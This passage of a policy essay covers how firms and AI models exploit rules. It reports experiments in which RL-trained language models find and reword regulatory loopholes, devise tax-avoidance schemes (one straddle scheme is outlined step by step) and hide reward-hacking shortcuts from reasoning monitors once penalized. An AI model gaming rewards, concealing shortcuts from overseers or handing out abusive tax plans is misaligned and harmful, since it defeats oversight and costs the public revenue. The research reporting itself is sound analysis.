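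Even a good pollution monitor measures a stand-in for what people want, which is mostly better health. A ton of sulfur dioxide released upwind of a large city does more damage than a ton released over an empty plain, but each uses up one allowance. A power company could meet the national limit while shifting its emissions upwind of cities.

Better measurement may also lead firms to neglect whatever is still unmeasured. Once a regulator trusts a figure, it can attach larger penalties to it, and firms may then divert more effort from competing tasks, as an English hospital diverted effort from follow-up eye appointments.

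### A regulator that acts on the figures

Gujarat's dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because they faced the harshest penalties. When the regulator found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, that share rose to more than 70 percent. A plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter, so an honest audit gave it little reason to spend money on filters.

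A companion experiment supports this reading. The same researchers had the Gujarat regulator double its inspections at randomly chosen plants, and reported in 2018 that compliance improved only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves, and extreme violations were the ones the regulator punished.

The strongest recent evidence is an experiment with 317 plants in Surat, a city in the same state, published in 2025 by Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues. All the plants had continuous monitors, but only about half, chosen at random, had to hold permits for the particulates they emitted. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the others. They had enough permits 99 percent of the time, while the others met their conventional limits only about two-thirds of the time. Since both groups had monitors, the difference came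 from how the regulator used the readings.

India has since adopted part of the earlier audit reform nationally. In August 2025 its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require environmental auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't require anyone to repeat auditors' readings or pay auditors for accuracy. Under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that nearly one in five posts at the central pollution board were vacant in May 2025, so even accurate audits may not lead to much enforcement.

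For similar reasons, the United States could lose some of the benefit of outside income reports. The IRS can catch a false tax return with a wage report only if it compares the two and follows up. The agency's advisory council has warned that budget and staff cuts may keep the tax gap near $700 billion in 2026, according to CFO Dive. The IRS also delayed an update of its tax gap estimates that was due in fall 2025, and its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are. Johnson argues that a review of the method may be reasonable but shouldn't hold up the figures, because without them Congress will find it harder to tell how the staff cuts have affected compliance.

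## Do AI systems exploit rules as companies do? Experiments with language models

Firms usually take months or years to find a way around a rule, and outsiders can rarely observe the process. Researchers can simulate this process with a language model and read every plan it writes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether a model trained to get good results under a rule would learn to defeat the rule's purpose without being told to look for loopholes.

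### Rules with their patches removed

Thirty-two of the systems are real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy, credit cards and basketball players' salaries. In each, people had found loopholes that regulators or companies later closed. The researchers removed these fixes from the rules and used them to check the model's plans. They also planted loopholes in 20 invented systems, and made the last 20 by rewriting those with fictional settings, such as a magical academy.

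They trained a model called Qwen3-30B by *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each round had four steps:

1. The model read the regulation, the scoring rules and all the patches so far, and wrote six plans.
2. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each plan to a hidden list of possible actions, worked out the consequences and added up the points.
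3. A plan that broke a patch earned no reward. Any other plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the round's plans.
4. Gemini wrote a patch against each successful exploit and added it to the next round's instructions.

In the airline system, a traveler earns a point for every dollar saved on the fare and 50 points for arriving. Suppose a flight from A to B costs $400, but a ticket from A to C with a change at B costs $250. Someone going to B can buy the cheaper ticket and leave the airport at B. Travelers call this hidden-city ticketing, and it earns 200 points instead of 50.

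The model's plan recommended doing this only with carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would continue to C. It advised against linking a frequent-flyer account to such bookings, because that would help the airline notice the pattern. It also suggested comparing fuel surcharges between airlines. The plan matched nine of the ten real amendments that the researchers had removed. But it told travelers to book seven to sixteen weeks ahead in a private browser window, and much of it reads like advice from a travel website. A plan that combines many known tricks can match many amendments without containing anything new.

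### What the training added

Across the 32 real regulations, the model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the historical patches, and 90.85 percent of the strategies it found matched at least one historical patch. Four other small models rediscovered 46 to 52 percent of those patches after the same training.

In the drug-patent run, the patches seemed to follow the order of events in real life. American law delays a generic drug for up to 30 months if the brand-name company sues over a patent, and companies used to obtain several of these delays in a row. The first patch limited them to one, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches restricted payments to generic makers for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited the practice of moving patients to slightly altered versions of a drug, which Congress has debated but not banned.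 Liu and colleagues call the matching order a tendency, not a guarantee. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and its training data probably included descriptions of all three practices.

The comparison with an untrained model suggests that prior knowledge explains much of the result. When asked for 60 plans, with no training and no patches, the original model found 53.75 percent of the historical patches, so training added only 7.5 percentage points. In the fictional systems, the untrained model did better than the trained one, with 61 percent against 52. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that training creates the habit of exploiting rules, and better evidence that a model asked for a high score will use loopholes it can already think of.

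Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because no one had written about the loopholes in the magical academy. Another result suggests training taught a general skill. A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented systems. The figure comes from the best of several saved versions of the model, so it may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

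### Twentyfold penalties and a hundred rounds

Each system's scoring rules deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. The researchers multiplied these penalties by factors from zero to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful loophole but made little difference to how many historical patches the model eventually rediscovered.

As with the banks that gave savers appliances, a penalty doesn't affect a plan that never incurs it. The training reward also depended on how plans ranked, so a larger penalty had no effect unless it changed which plan ranked higher. Removing the penalties also made little difference, which suggests that they weren't restraining the model. The experiment therefore confirms that heavier penalties do little to prevent avoidance, but it doesn't show whether they would deter a model from plain violations that someone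 is likely to detect.

Five of the systems ran for 100 rounds instead of ten, and the model kept finding new loopholes until the end.

| Regulation | Loopholes found in 100 rounds | Round with the best score (counting from 0) | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | None |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17 percent |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | None |
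| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | None |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | None |

The 219 loopholes support the view that patching never ends, but new loopholes were apparently worth less as patches accumulated. No system's best score came after round 50, and two systems had their best scores in the first two rounds. As with bank capital, a regulator cares about how much each new loophole is worth as well as how many there are.

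Liu and colleagues are less reassured by the falling scores. Many late plans kept the original mechanism but described it in more compliant-sounding language, much as Volkswagen gave its test detector a harmless name in its documents. They blame the patches, which often forbade the result that had scored well but not the method used to reach it. Gemini wrote those patches immediately after each exploit, and a human drafter with time to think might do better. The model did act like a company in this respect, since Kane's banks behaved in a similar way.

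The models' built-in safeguards gave little protection. A model often refused when the researchers told it outright to hack the system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked for a high score. When asked to review its own plans, the trained model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploits. It was good at spotting plans that raised an obvious legal or ethical issue but poor at spotting those that relied on an ambiguous procedure, a weakness that employees share to some extent.

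### What a simulation without courts can show

Gemini simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged whether each plan matched a historical one, so its mistakes could affect every result. Human checks mostly supported its output. On 100 pairs of plans and patches, Gemini's judgment matched the final human label 93 times, while the two people who labeled each pair agreed 83 times. People also accepted about 90 percent of Gemini's interpretations of what a plan would do.

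The trained model might still have learned to write plans that Gemini scores highly instead of learning to exploit the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the Qwen model pairs of plans and asked which one Gemini would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than chance. This is some evidence against that possibility, but it isn't conclusive, because training can give a model a habit that it can't describe.

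The list of actions may be a bigger problem. In 18 of 64 plans that people checked, Gemini recorded no action because the plan described legitimate conduct that wasn't on the list. If honest conduct often can't score, a model will drift toward exploits simply because little else is rewarded, whereas real businesses can usually make money honestly.

The reward also included a bonus for beating the best score so far, while new patches kept removing the plans that had earned that score. This combination pushed the model to keep looking for new plans, although the instructions never mentioned loopholes. The setup is unusual for a chatbot, but a company whose managers have to beat last year's profit is under similar pressure.

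No judge, auditor or human reviewer took part in the study. A plan only had to satisfy the wording of the patches, so the study tested detailed rules but not the remedies that seem to work best against companies, such as a court that looks past a plan's wording. Liu and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real-world damage.

### Models as tax advisers

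Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether language models could devise tax schemes that would work. They collected 36 known American schemes, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. Public descriptions leave out the details, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct each one. The researchers then gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked them to devise a scheme. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 plans from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

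One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The figures here are invented:

1. A taxpayer holds 90 percent of a common trust fund, a type of pooled investment, and the fund buys a straddle. One side falls by $1 million and the other rises by $1 million.
2. The fund sells the losing side, and the taxpayer reports 90 percent of the loss, or $900,000.
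3. The other investors put in more money, which reduces the taxpayer's share to 10 percent.
4. Later in the same year the fund sells the winning side, and the taxpayer reports only $100,000 of the gain.

The fund has made nothing, but the taxpayer has an $800,000 loss to deduct from other income. Congress had restricted straddles that put the loss in one year and the gain in the next, and this plan avoids the restriction by selling both sides in the same year. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents and found no earlier version of the plan.

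A court might well reject the plan. Like Son of BOSS, it produces a large tax loss without an economic loss, and the economic substance doctrine exists for such cases. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a *viable* position, which has enough legal basis that a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties, from a *correct* one, which would win in court. Many real schemes are viable but not correct, and their users hope that nobody will examine them.

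The models were much worse at telling good schemes from bad ones. The researchers broke each of the 36 schemes by changing one step, then asked newer models whether the result was viable. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Claude 4 accepted 20. Anyone using these models would have needed to have each idea checked by an expert, and experts often charge over $1,000 an hour. The two models that devised schemes date from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the scores are weak evidence of what a tax adviser could do with AI now.

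Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, use a language model only to turn plain English into computer code that represents a few corporate and tax laws from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Bermuda. A conventional search program then tries different ways for a company to set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them. All the structures the researchers compare earn the same revenue, so in a well-designed system they should pay roughly the same tax. If some keep much more of their profit than others, the law probably has a loophole.

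The program found that the most profitable structures relied unusually often on two Dutch provisions. These are part of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a well-known scheme that companies used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020. Since the researchers had supplied the laws that make the scheme possible, finding it again was a fairly easy test. The method is still promising for legislators because it can show which provision causes the problem. Its main drawback is that people have to translate the law into code, which is slow even for a few sections.

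### Penalizing what a model writes down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating, a source of evidence that bank examiners lack. A developer who finds such signs may be tempted to penalize them in training.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the answers associated with reward hacking rose by 26 percent, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning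 them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the features are a fair measure of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

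A firm that learns to keep incriminating remarks out of its emails does something similar, but it acts on the advice of a lawyer, who knows about the concealment. Nobody at Google told the model to hide anything. Recent models also often identify their situation as a possible test, which adds to the difficulties described in the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

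### When regulators and firms both use AI

A regulator can use a loophole-finding model as easily as a firm can, and can do so first. Liu and colleagues suggest testing a proposed rule this way before it takes effect, with human experts checking the model's findings. Suppose a draft has ten loopholes and the drafters' model finds six, close to the SocioHack rate. If a firm's model also finds six and the two searches are unrelated, the firm will find an average of 2.4 of the four loopholes the drafters missed. If both models find the same six, the firm will find none of those four.

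The second case is probably closer to the truth, because easy loopholes are easy for everyone to find and many people use the same few models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that models and the evaluators that score them can develop the same blind spots. A blind spot that drafters share with firms does no harm until someone gets a better model. Both drafters and firms can then run the test again.

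Drafters can also tolerate more false alarms than firms can. If a model wrongly reports a loophole, the drafters waste an expert's time or add an unnecessary clause. A firm that relies on a loophole that doesn't exist may owe the tax, interest and a penalty. Models' tendency to approve broken schemes is therefore a bigger problem for firms, at least where audits are common. Too many unnecessary clauses would still burden honest businesses, and each could contain its own loophole.

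Better models would help whoever has them, so a government could buy early or exclusive access to the strongest ones and spend months checking a draft rule with them before publishing it. This is plausible for a tax agency facing ordinary companies, but much less so for an agency writing rules about AI, because developers have their newest models before any agency does. Agencies also tend to adopt new technology slowly and cautiously, so they may not benefit much from early access even if they get it.

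The regulator's most distinctive power is to decide what a firm has to do to succeed. The regulator can replace a list of prohibitions with a license, require more disclosure, or give disputes to a specialist tribunal that works faster than ordinary courts. Firms then gain less from clever readings of the rules. These measures also slow harmless activity, which may be acceptable for a few dangerous kinds of work but not for the whole economy.

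Despite these advantages, cheap advice removes a protection that most laws have relied on unintentionally. If a tax plan costs $50,000 in legal fees, only people who would save more than that will buy it. If a model can produce the plan for $50, small firms can do what only large ones did before, in areas of law that have never faced much scrutiny. Some of the frictions Fleischer described would remain, such as the worse governance a company accepts by moving to Bermuda.

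Firms move faster than their regulators, as in Kane's account, and much of a legislature's delay is deliberate. Agencies can move faster than legislatures, but a court may strike down a patch that skips public comment, as in the Liberty Global case. A legislature could authorize temporary patches that take effect at once and expire unless it confirms them. That would shorten the delay without giving up consultation, although firms would face rules that might change at short notice.

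AI could make standards more attractive than they are now by designing a different scheme for each client. In the earlier example of Kaplow's argument, a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. For one shelter sold to 500 clients, a rule costs 1,500 in total and a standard costs 5,100. If a model designed a different scheme for each client, 500 separate rules would cost more than 500,000, while the standard would still cost 5,100. The standard is only an advantage, however, if courts can handle 500 cases in which no ruling settles the next one. Models might help by predicting how a judge would decide, but if firms could consult the same predictor, they would search for plans that it wrongly approves.

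A regulator has to publish its rules, while a firm can keep its plans private. SocioHack reproduced part of this imbalance. The model could read every patch but not the simulator's workings, and that was enough for it to find loopholes. Secret laws would be worse than the problem, but a regulator can keep secret whom it will inspect. It can also learn about private conduct from third parties, as tax agencies learn about wages from employers.

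Under most regulation, a single successful exploit does limited damage, so the claim that firms need only one success while the regulator has to stop every attempt exaggerates the danger. A tax shelter that works for two years costs the government two years of some people's tax, and the government may recover part of it later. The claim is much stronger where one success does permanent harm or makes the next one easier. If an AI developer used a loophole to train a model that a safety rule was meant to prevent, closing the loophole the following year would not undo the training, and the developer would have a better model for studying the revised rule.
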